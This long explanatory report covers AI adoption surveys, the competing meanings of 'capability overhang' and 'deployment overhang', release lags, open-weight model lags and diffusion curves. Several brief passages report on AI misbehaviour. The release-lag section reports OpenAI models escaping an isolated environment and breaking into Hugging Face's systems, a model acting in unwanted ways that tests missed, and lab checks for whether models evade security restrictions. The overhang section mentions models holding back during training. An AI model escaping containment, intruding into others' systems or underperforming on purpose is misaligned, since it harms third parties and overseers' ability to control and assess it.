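The US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the national figure as 24.6 per cent for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025. Other surveys give far higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with one by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in four countries.

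| Source | Share of firms | Who was asked or observed | What counts as adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | 24.6% | US businesses, September–October 2026 | Use in any business function in the last two weeks |
| Ramp, from Benaich | 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's records, September 2026 | Any payment for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, published in early 2026 | The firm actively uses AI |
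| McKinsey, from Benaich | Nearly 90% | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the firms. The Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) finds a rate of 40.7 per cent in the Census data among firms with at least 250 employees, averaged over the six surveys to early October. A Census working paper, described in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment.

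Whether a lag counts as over can depend on the data source. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI above half, less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT. The post applies this figure to all businesses, but it comes from Ramp's customers, who are not a random sample. The Census measure puts adoption at only about half that level.

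Changes in survey wording can also look like changes in adoption. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the Census figure rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18 per cent when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of "in producing goods or services". On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, so later readings may not be comparable with the 24.6 per cent.

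The estimate that at least 700 million people use AI each week dates from February 2026. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) cite a Gallup poll in which 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. They also note that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet reached in about five. Use also deepened, with the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task rising from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. But the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

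### Investment in AI and gains from using it

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual US economy with one in which spending on data centre construction had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Imported equipment, which does not add to US output, accounted for about 1 percentage point of the spending. In the model, the Federal Reserve also raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which holds back other investment such as housing. Adding the effect of the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6 per cent.

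An earlier calculation by Furman gave a very different impression. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1 per cent a year without data centres and information-processing technology. That calculation removed one category of spending and left the rest unchanged. The 2026 simulation accounts for what would have happened instead, including fewer imports and lower interest rates.

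The 0.3 per cent measures demand for construction and equipment. A new data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody ever uses its computers. Furman leaves out productivity gains from AI, and considers the signs of them so far "debatable and not large".

Direct evidence on use also shows little effect. Carollo and colleagues, working mostly in June 2026, find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began too early for generative AI to explain it. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Tabarrok notes that 95.7 per cent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February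 2026 reported no effect on their total employment.

Investment and use could also move in opposite directions. Furman's model implies that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. This could happen even if firms were using AI more than ever.

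## The competing meanings of capability overhang and deployment overhang

Adoption surveys count the people who use AI, but they don't show how much more those people could do with it. Many writers call this unused potential a capability overhang. "Overhang" already had another meaning in AI debates, and it has since gained several more. It can refer to idle computer chips, to a model's skills that nobody has noticed, or to skills that people know about but don't use. Someone who warns that the overhang is growing may be forecasting a sudden jump in AI's abilities, or may only mean that office workers use ChatGPT too little.

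### Spare computing power

The oldest of these meanings is the *hardware overhang*, also called a compute overhang. It exists when there is more computing power than current methods can use well, so that a better method could scale up at once. Suppose a developer has enough chips to train a model with 100 times the computing power it used for its largest one, but making models larger no longer improves them. If someone then invents a method that keeps improving with scale, the developer can take the whole hundredfold step in a single training run. The same step would normally take about four years at the threefold annual growth in effective compute that Davidson assumed.

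The term goes back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which used it in discussing how fast takeoff would be. In July 2020, soon after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones gave it a broader meaning in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He described an overhang as a time when people could already build transformative AI but haven't realised it. He worried that GPT-3 would prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger within months. In this version, the unused resource is money as much as hardware. Jones cited the Apollo programme, which took a share of GDP worth about $1 trillion today, to show that governments could in principle spend on that scale.

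By early 2023 the term had so many meanings that Zach Stein-Perlman, another LessWrong writer, suggested dropping it. For *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considers this useless, because with good enough methods a tiny amount of hardware would do. A claim about hardware therefore means little unless it also specifies how good the algorithms are. The world's total stock of chips matters less for forecasting than how many a laboratory uses and how many more it could use. If the term must stay, Stein-Perlman would use "compute overhang" to mean the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

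One commenter objected that this definition has little to do with Bostrom's concern, which was what happens after someone builds AGI. The first AGI will probably run on inefficient algorithms. If it then helps improve them, the same chips will yield much more intelligence, even if nobody can make the training runs any larger. The commenter proposed separate terms for overhangs before and after AGI. Another reader defended the idea that Stein-Perlman had dismissed, arguing that it matters a great deal whether AGI is one or two insights away from needing much less computing power than today's largest training runs.

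### A training cluster as a workforce

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run a very large number of copies. Some people call this an overhang too. A comment on Stein-Perlman's post lists the difference between the compute needed to build a model and the compute needed to run it as one meaning of "compute overhang", which dates this usage to about 2023.

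A standard rule of thumb gives the size of the effect. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and generating a token takes about two. In the time it took to train on D tokens, the same computers could therefore generate about 3D, whatever the size of the model. If training took T seconds and each copy writes s tokens a second:

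number of copies ≈ 3D ÷ (T × s)

For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens over 100 days, with each copy writing 50 tokens a second, this gives about 70,000 copies. The real number could be much lower, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they process it in training. It could also be higher if the developer used a lot of extra computing power for later stages of training.

Davidson's talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes this abundance of labour as the main change once AI can do all the cognitive work of researchers at an AI laboratory. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds that the difference between training and running costs grows quickly as investment rises. One reason is that developers who spend more usually train on more tokens without letting training take proportionally longer, so D rises faster than T in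 the formula.

### Abilities that nobody has found

*Eliciting* an ability means getting a model to show it, through better instructions, tools or further training. An *elicitation overhang* exists when a model can do more than anyone has yet got it to do. Frontier capability means what frontier models can do when used well, so this overhang is a gap between the capability curve and people's measurements of it, and does not measure how many people use AI.

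The idea of a capability overhang was around before the phrase. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, argued that a model's general performance improves predictably with scale while its specific abilities are hard to foresee. That November, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the paper, discussed a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in language models as they grew, from arithmetic to Swahili proverbs. Researchers knew of these only because someone had built a test for each one. Writing in *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) concluded that models had a "capabilities overhang" and asked how many abilities nobody had thought to test for.

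A better-known remark came four months later, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Import AI 321*, Clark (2023) wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and that the same had been true of GPT-3. Clark added that people would find out together over the following years, and that the full range of possible misuse was also unknown. Clark also called the applications of the time "the comparatively dumb ones". That remark is partly about use, so this statement of the elicitation sense also touches on the later sense.

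People disagree about whether such an overhang still exists. In 2025, LessWrong users debated a claim that AI companies were creating one by rushing to build new models before they understood the old ones. People did not know most of GPT-3's abilities when it came out, and an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brought large gains. If researchers can now get much more out of a three-year-old model than they could at its release, the same will probably be true of today's models in three years. On this view, the fact that nobody can name a hidden ability today is weak evidence that none exist. The danger is that a model might exceed a safety rule's limit on ability long before any test showed it.

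Sceptics thought companies had already found most of the easy gains. Since GPT-4, developers had made heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A model's results on those tasks give a rough ceiling for what it might do on messier ones with better elicitation. Claude Opus 4 could fix 67 per cent of the software bugs in a standard test using only a command line, compared with 74 per cent in a fuller setup. METR had put a lot of work into eliciting better results from models, but gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the next ones. Some sceptics also said that when models failed to follow an unfamiliar program or find a hard bug, they didn't seem clever enough. A perfect prompt might help, but writing it takes human intelligence, so the person who wrote it deserves some of the credit.

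The two sides were partly talking about different tasks. Coding tools earn money, so companies work hard on them. Far fewer people had tried to make a model good at running a small shop, and even some sceptics thought models' mistakes there came from poor elicitation. The ceiling argument also assumes that a model's results in training reflect its real ability, which would be false if the model were holding back. One sceptic accepted that the success of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, had revealed a large overhang in earlier models. Another suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with the best possible elicitation, which would let people measure the overhang as a lag in time.

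### What OpenAI measured

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* gave "capability overhang" the meaning now common outside safety research: the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Under this definition, the abilities may already be well known and on sale.

OpenAI did not keep to one definition, even within a single month. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from it, which concerns impact rather than use. Three days later, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) of an overhang between those who take advantage of AI and everybody else. His definition compares some users with others and leaves out what the model can do.

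The figures in OpenAI's report fit Osborne's version best. A reasoning model generates tokens for its own use before it answers, usually more for harder questions. OpenAI counted these reasoning tokens and called them "thinking capabilities". It included only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, so that everyone had the same tools. It compared the user at the 95th percentile, whom it called a power user, with the median user.

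| Comparison | Reasoning tokens per user | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Power user and median Plus user | 7 times as many | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee and typical Plus user | 15 times | More than 5 times |
| Leading and lagging countries, Plus users | 3 times | Not given |

If the first row describes the same people in both columns, power users also sent more than twice as many messages. Much of the sevenfold difference would then come from using ChatGPT more often, and the rest from asking it to do harder things. The comparison with employees may also be uneven, since a few extremely heavy users can raise an average but hardly affect a median. On the other hand, that comparison leaves out the coding tools that OpenAI's engineers mainly use.

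OpenAI found other signs of shallow use. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19 per cent had never tried data analysis, 14 per cent had never used a reasoning model and 12 per cent had never used search. In a survey of 9,000 workers, those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. That may be because the features save time, or because people whose work suits AI use more of its features.

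None of this measures the distance between users and what the model can do, and OpenAI admits in a footnote that its proxy misses the true ceiling. If every subscriber used a tenth of a model's potential, the ratio between power users and typical users would be 1, and the overhang would seem to have vanished. If power users doubled their use and nobody else changed, the ratio would rise to 14. Reasoning tokens also measure effort rather than benefit. Someone who wants help with a polite email loses nothing by using few of them. OpenAI says the overhang is widening, but a comparison of users at one time cannot show a trend.

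The sample of Plus subscribers is also biased, because $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries and the people who pay it there are probably unusually keen users. This may help explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges this bias, but argues that its estimate is low overall because it excludes the most advanced users, who pay for a more expensive plan.

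In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans offers a less flattering explanation for shallow use. He thinks talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that many people want enough to keep using. In early 2026 ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5 per cent of them paid. Four out of five had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or less than three a day. Evans says these people use it a couple of times a week at most, which doesn't follow, since someone who sent two messages every day would also be under 1,000. But the figures suggest that ChatGPT had not become central to most users' lives.

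Evans argues that a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to ask a chatbot. A chatbot may be the wrong product for them, and the right one may come from another company that builds on the same models. OpenAI partly agrees. In its product plan, *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo accepts that raw intelligence won't be enough and promises an assistant that remembers a user's goals and acts without waiting for a question. Simo and Evans both expect the solution to come from products, but they disagree about whether the existing product has already proved itself and whether OpenAI will be the company to build the next one.

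### Deployment overhang

"Deployment overhang" is a newer term. Its earliest dated use by an identifiable author seems to be in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. The paper uses it to mean that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Anthropic timed how long Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

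Anthropic's main argument is based on how smooth that rise was. If better models were the only cause, the time should have jumped whenever a new one came out. Users seem to have been learning to trust the tool and giving it harder work, which suggests that existing models could already have worked alone for longer. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, so they were still monitoring its work.

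This is decent evidence that an overhang exists, but it doesn't show how large the overhang is. Anthropic warns against comparing the 45 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon, because time horizons measure how long tasks take humans, and Claude may do the same task much faster. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. New models came out during those months, so some of that gain may reflect better models rather than more trust in them.

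Others use "deployment overhang" more loosely. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deployment Overhang*, an undated entry, applies it to any useful ability of a released tool that workers rarely use, making it a synonym for OpenAI's capability overhang. The phrase could equally describe a model that a developer has built but not released. *Beware delaying public deployment*, for example, warns about a large gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. Dated examples of the phrase with that meaning are hard to find, and "release lag" is a clearer term, because calling this a deployment overhang would be confusing when a company's own staff already use the model every day.

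*Agency overhang* sounds similar to Anthropic's term, but it means nearly the opposite. Anthropic's term describes a model that could act alone if people let it. *The Agency Overhang* describes models whose other abilities have advanced further than their ability to plan and act. Such a model could not act alone, but it might become dangerous quickly once somebody fixed that weakness.

### One discovery under each meaning

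In September 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for a forthcoming book. In 45 minutes the model built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, and added a script, voices, music and sound effects. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) admits he did not know the model could use Blender until it did. He defines the capability overhang as the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them, which is OpenAI's sense of the term, but his example of a skill he did not know about is closer to Clark's sense.

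| Meaning | Does the trailer show an overhang? | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No; it reveals nothing about idle chips | Larger training runs, or fewer spare chips |
| Copies of a trained model | No; but every copy has the same skill | Customers' work filling the chips, or models that cost more to run |
| Elicitation | Only if nobody else knew of the skill | More testing, better tools, further training |
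| Use | Yes, if many people would benefit from the skill | Better products, training, or simply hearing about it |
| Unused autonomy | Not here, since Mollick let the model work alone | Experience, and easier ways to supervise a model |
| Unreleased models | No; GPT-6 Astra was on sale | Earlier release |

Mollick's surprise is weak evidence of an elicitation overhang. OpenAI may have tested the model on Blender before release, and other users may have tried it already. The model also needed no clever prompting, so the skill was easy to find once someone asked for a film. The evidence for a use gap is better, because Mollick studies AI for a living and still came across the skill by accident. Most people who could use it have probably never heard of it, though Evans might answer that a good product would have made them aware of it.

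Shrinking one overhang can enlarge another. When researchers discover a new skill, the elicitation overhang shrinks, but the known use gap grows until other people take the skill up. More oddly, OpenAI's ratio can rise when someone uses the model more fully. Making the film presumably took a lot of reasoning tokens, so if Mollick were a Plus subscriber and already a heavy user, it would raise the ratio and OpenAI would report a larger overhang.

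Shrinking an overhang is not always clearly desirable. Developers use up a hardware overhang by training larger models, which many people who worry about the overhang don't want them to do. If developers pause instead, spare hardware may build up, and some people oppose a pause for that reason. Elicitation involves a similar choice. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* considers agents, systems that let a language model take actions. If agents are weak only because few people have worked on them, the neglected improvements are "dry tinder", and researchers will make them all in a rush once there is more money in it. Working on agents earlier would slow progress later. It would also attract investment to AI in general and could leave less time to respond to the risks, so the post is ambivalent about improving agents.

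## The gap between a laboratory's best model and what others can use

The best AI model is often not on sale. The *release lag* is the time between when a developer first has a capability and when outsiders can use it. Developers control most of this lag, though governments sometimes lengthen it. Outsiders cannot lose access to a capability once someone publishes a model with that capability for anyone to download.

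### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI moves a model to the next stage only after reviewing the safety of the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an isolated environment without internet access. The model has not yet had all the safety training a product needs, so the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring.

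OpenAI's staff then begin using the model in their ordinary work, for instance through an employees' version of ChatGPT. This gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI considers a big change in risk. Before allowing this access, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions. It also replays records of earlier programming sessions to see how the model would have acted. OpenAI uses what staff learn to help decide whether to release the model.

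Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts that its monitoring raised during staff use. It publishes test results in a system card. Programmes such as Daybreak, for cyber defence, give vetted specialists access to more of a model's abilities than the public gets.

A model that passes every review can still cost too much for most people to use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Later that month, it announced two faster and cheaper models trained with similar methods (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*).

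### When the clock starts

Training produces many successive versions of a model, and a skill may appear in one of them weeks before anybody tests for it. The release lag could be measured from that point, or from when training ends, a test first shows the skill, staff start using the model, or the developer announces the model. Outsiders often know only the announcement date. The end of the lag is uncertain too, because partners get access before the public does, and the public may get only some of the model's abilities.

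Anthropic's dates for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 allow several answers:

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Staff begin using Mythos Preview, 24 February | Selected partners get it, 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | The public gets Fable 5, 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Staff begin using Mythos Preview, 24 February | The public gets Fable 5, 9 June | 15 weeks |
| Staff begin using Mythos Preview, 24 February | Anthropic offers everyone the same cybersecurity skills | Unfinished when Mythos 5.1 came out |

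Fable 5 was a later model, so the 9 and 15 weeks measure how long the public waited for a level of ability rather than for a particular system. The last row is unfinished because Anthropic kept restricting the versions with the strongest cybersecurity skills. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

In other cases, only the minimum length of the gap is known. Epoch AI's database of models dates the first publication about OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and the model's release to 16 April 2025, almost 17 weeks later. The model must have worked for some time before OpenAI announced it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Two months later the model was still in limited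 internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had paused even staff access for a time, after the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed.

An average of such cases would mean little, because they start from different events. It would also understate the gap if it covered only released models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Such a model has no release lag to average, even though its capabilities existed.

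### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

A model's risks can delay its release. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards. A safety committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI can also delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

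Holding a model back can also advertise it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's handling of Mythos to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI promoted the model's abilities while withholding it because it might be used to produce disinformation and spam. The article accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified.

The cost of running a model can also limit what others do with it. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Few customers could pay for that many agents, so some of what a developer can do with a model may stay out of their reach even after release. Chips that serve customers also can't be used for the developer's own research, which a strong model might speed up.

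A model earns nothing from customers until they can use it, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime. OpenAI has argued that a laboratory can fall behind its competitors if it alone holds back, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's case for common rules.

Fundraising may add to the pressure. On 2 June 2026, a day after announcing its plan to list on the stock market, Anthropic said that all customers would get Mythos-class models within weeks (9to5Mac, *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases*, 2026). Fable 5 came out a week later. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, since Anthropic also had to have its safeguards ready.

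### Two government interventions in June 2026

The order of 12 June that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is-informed letter". It told the company it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders knew its contents mainly through Anthropic.

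In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). These organisations regained the version with fewer safeguards before the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The government delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had already been previewing it with officials for a month. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the limits after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model. OpenAI then set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*,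 2026). The public therefore waited 13 days longer than the first companies, and at least six weeks from the first government previews.

It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. An executive order that month had called for a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its own delay voluntary. OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Axios reports that the administration pushed for the staggered release, and that OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models.

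### Why release moves in jumps

The gap grows between releases and shrinks with each new one. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by one point a week on some test, and the developer releases a new model every 13 weeks, when that model is six weeks old. The public is 6 points behind on release day and 19 points behind just before the next release. On average, the public is 12.5 weeks behind, although no model waited more than six weeks for release.

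The capability of a laboratory's best model rises steadily, but the laboratory releases models only at intervals. Outsiders see only the releases, so they may mistake one for a sudden advance.

If a government withdraws the newest model two weeks after its release, the public must go back to the previous one. The gap jumps from 8 points to 21 overnight, while the developer's best model keeps improving at the same pace. If the government allows the withdrawn model back three weeks later, the gap falls from 24 points to 11.

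The real withdrawal was similar, but Anthropic's customers could switch to another company's model, so the capability of the best model available to the public may have fallen by less than that of the best model Anthropic offered. The order also kept foreign employees from using the models, and a longer ban on their use might have slowed Anthropic's research and its later gains in capability.

### How far open-weight models trail

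An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and change it. Users can remove its safeguards, and a government cannot easily recall downloaded copies. The release of a comparable open-weight model is therefore important when a laboratory's best model has a dangerous ability.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag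 was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores about 153.5, had come out five months earlier. By the stricter rule, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind on its first day. Such a lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

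yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag only on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. The lag is the time since a closed model first scored at least as high on a different index. By this measure GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 while Fable 5 scored 60, so it was further from the frontier than the short lag might suggest.

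Lags also differ by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates for cybersecurity and for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate cybersecurity estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
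| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AI Security Institute, from Semafor | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Semafor describes open-weight models as closing the gap in cybersecurity, but Epoch's estimates of the gap in general capability rose slightly, from three months to four. That increase is small compared with the two-month difference that results from the choice of rule.

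Epoch warns that its general estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public results, including some unreleased models from closed laboratories. For example, its database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and without a score.

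The open-weight lag therefore mostly measures distance from the best released models. An estimate of the distance from frontier capability must also include the time developers keep closed models internal before release. If a developer's staff use a model for 15 weeks before release, as in the Mythos case, and open-weight models match it four months after release, anyone can download that level of capability about seven and a half months after staff first used it.

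## How adoption spreads and why output follows later

Once anyone can buy or download a model, the next delay is the time people take to adopt it. Writers call this the *diffusion lag*, but they disagree on whether it ends when somebody first uses the technology, when a majority does, when people have reorganised their work around it, or when it visibly affects output. Electric motors in American factories show how far apart these dates can be. The dates below come from Devine (1983), a history of the change from steam to electric power, and from Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarises research by the economist Paul David.

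| End of the lag | What happened | Time since the first power stations, in the early 1880s |
|---|---|---|
| First use | A factory ran machinery with an electric motor, about 1884 | A few years |
| Majority use | Electricity overtook steam as the main source of factory power, by 1920 | Nearly 40 years |
| Reorganised work | Factories with a separate motor on each machine became common, in the 1920s | About 40 years |
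| Effect on output | Productivity growth accelerated, 1919–29 | 40 to 50 years |

Many individuals reached the first two points quickly with generative AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a national survey in which 39.4 per cent of American adults under 65 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who had adopted the personal computer after three years. At one elite college, 80 per cent of students had adopted AI within two years. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) attributes this speed partly to students being able to use AI for free on devices they already owned.

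Reorganised work is harder to date because it has no accepted test. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes measuring AI adoption from a firm's software records. It counts use as recurring after three active weeks, and as part of the firm's workflow when 60 per cent of that use involves several steps. Both thresholds are defaults that nobody has checked against what happened at real firms.

### The logistic curve

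The logistic curve, which adoption usually follows, has the formula:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A is the share of people or firms that have adopted by time t, t₀ is the date when half have, and k sets the speed. Adoption grows at a rate of kA(1 − A). Growth is slow at first because there are few users for others to copy, and slow at the end because few are left to persuade.

The ratio of adopters to non-adopters is e^(k(t − t₀)). It rises from 1/9 at 10 per cent adoption to 9 at 90 per cent, an 81-fold increase that takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k, years.

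Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about 78 per cent in 1929. A logistic curve through those figures has an annual growth rate, k, of about 0.14, so going from 10 to 90 per cent would take about 30 years. According to the Census Bureau, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in the eleven months to October 2026. If every firm eventually adopts AI, k is about 0.49 and going from 10 to 90 per cent would take about nine years.

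AI therefore seems to be spreading three and a half times as fast as electric motors did, but the two figures measure different things. The figure for motors is a share of all the power used, while the Census counts any recent use of AI. By the Census standard, a factory with one electric motor and fifty steam-driven machines would already have adopted electricity.

The nine-year estimate also assumes that adoption will reach 100 per cent. If the ceiling is a lower value M, then M replaces the 1 in the numerator. While adoption is far below the ceiling, the curve is close to Me^(−kt₀) × e^(kt), which is exponential growth at rate k. Early data are therefore enough to estimate k, but not M and t₀ separately, because a low ceiling that adoption will soon reach fits the data about as well as a high one that it will reach much later.

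The Census figures are no longer very early, but they still do not determine the ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 40 per cent and a k of 0.82 passes through both readings, as does the curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent. Halfway between the readings, the two curves differ by only 0.3 percentage points. By October 2031, the curve with the lower ceiling has levelled off just under 40 per cent, while the other has reached 79 per cent.

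The logistic shape is an assumption. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) instead fits a Gompertz curve, which grows fastest at about 37 per cent of its ceiling and then takes longer to level off than a logistic curve. Language models had the highest growth rate of the technologies it compared, but the data cover only the early part of language models' spread. Adoption may also fall, which a logistic curve never does. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes how innovations spreading through networks can go through booms and busts, and says that few researchers have built formal models of how AI spreads.

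### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly, because each stage from invention to adaptation has its own speed limit. The table combines Narayanan's talk on the essay with examples from *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

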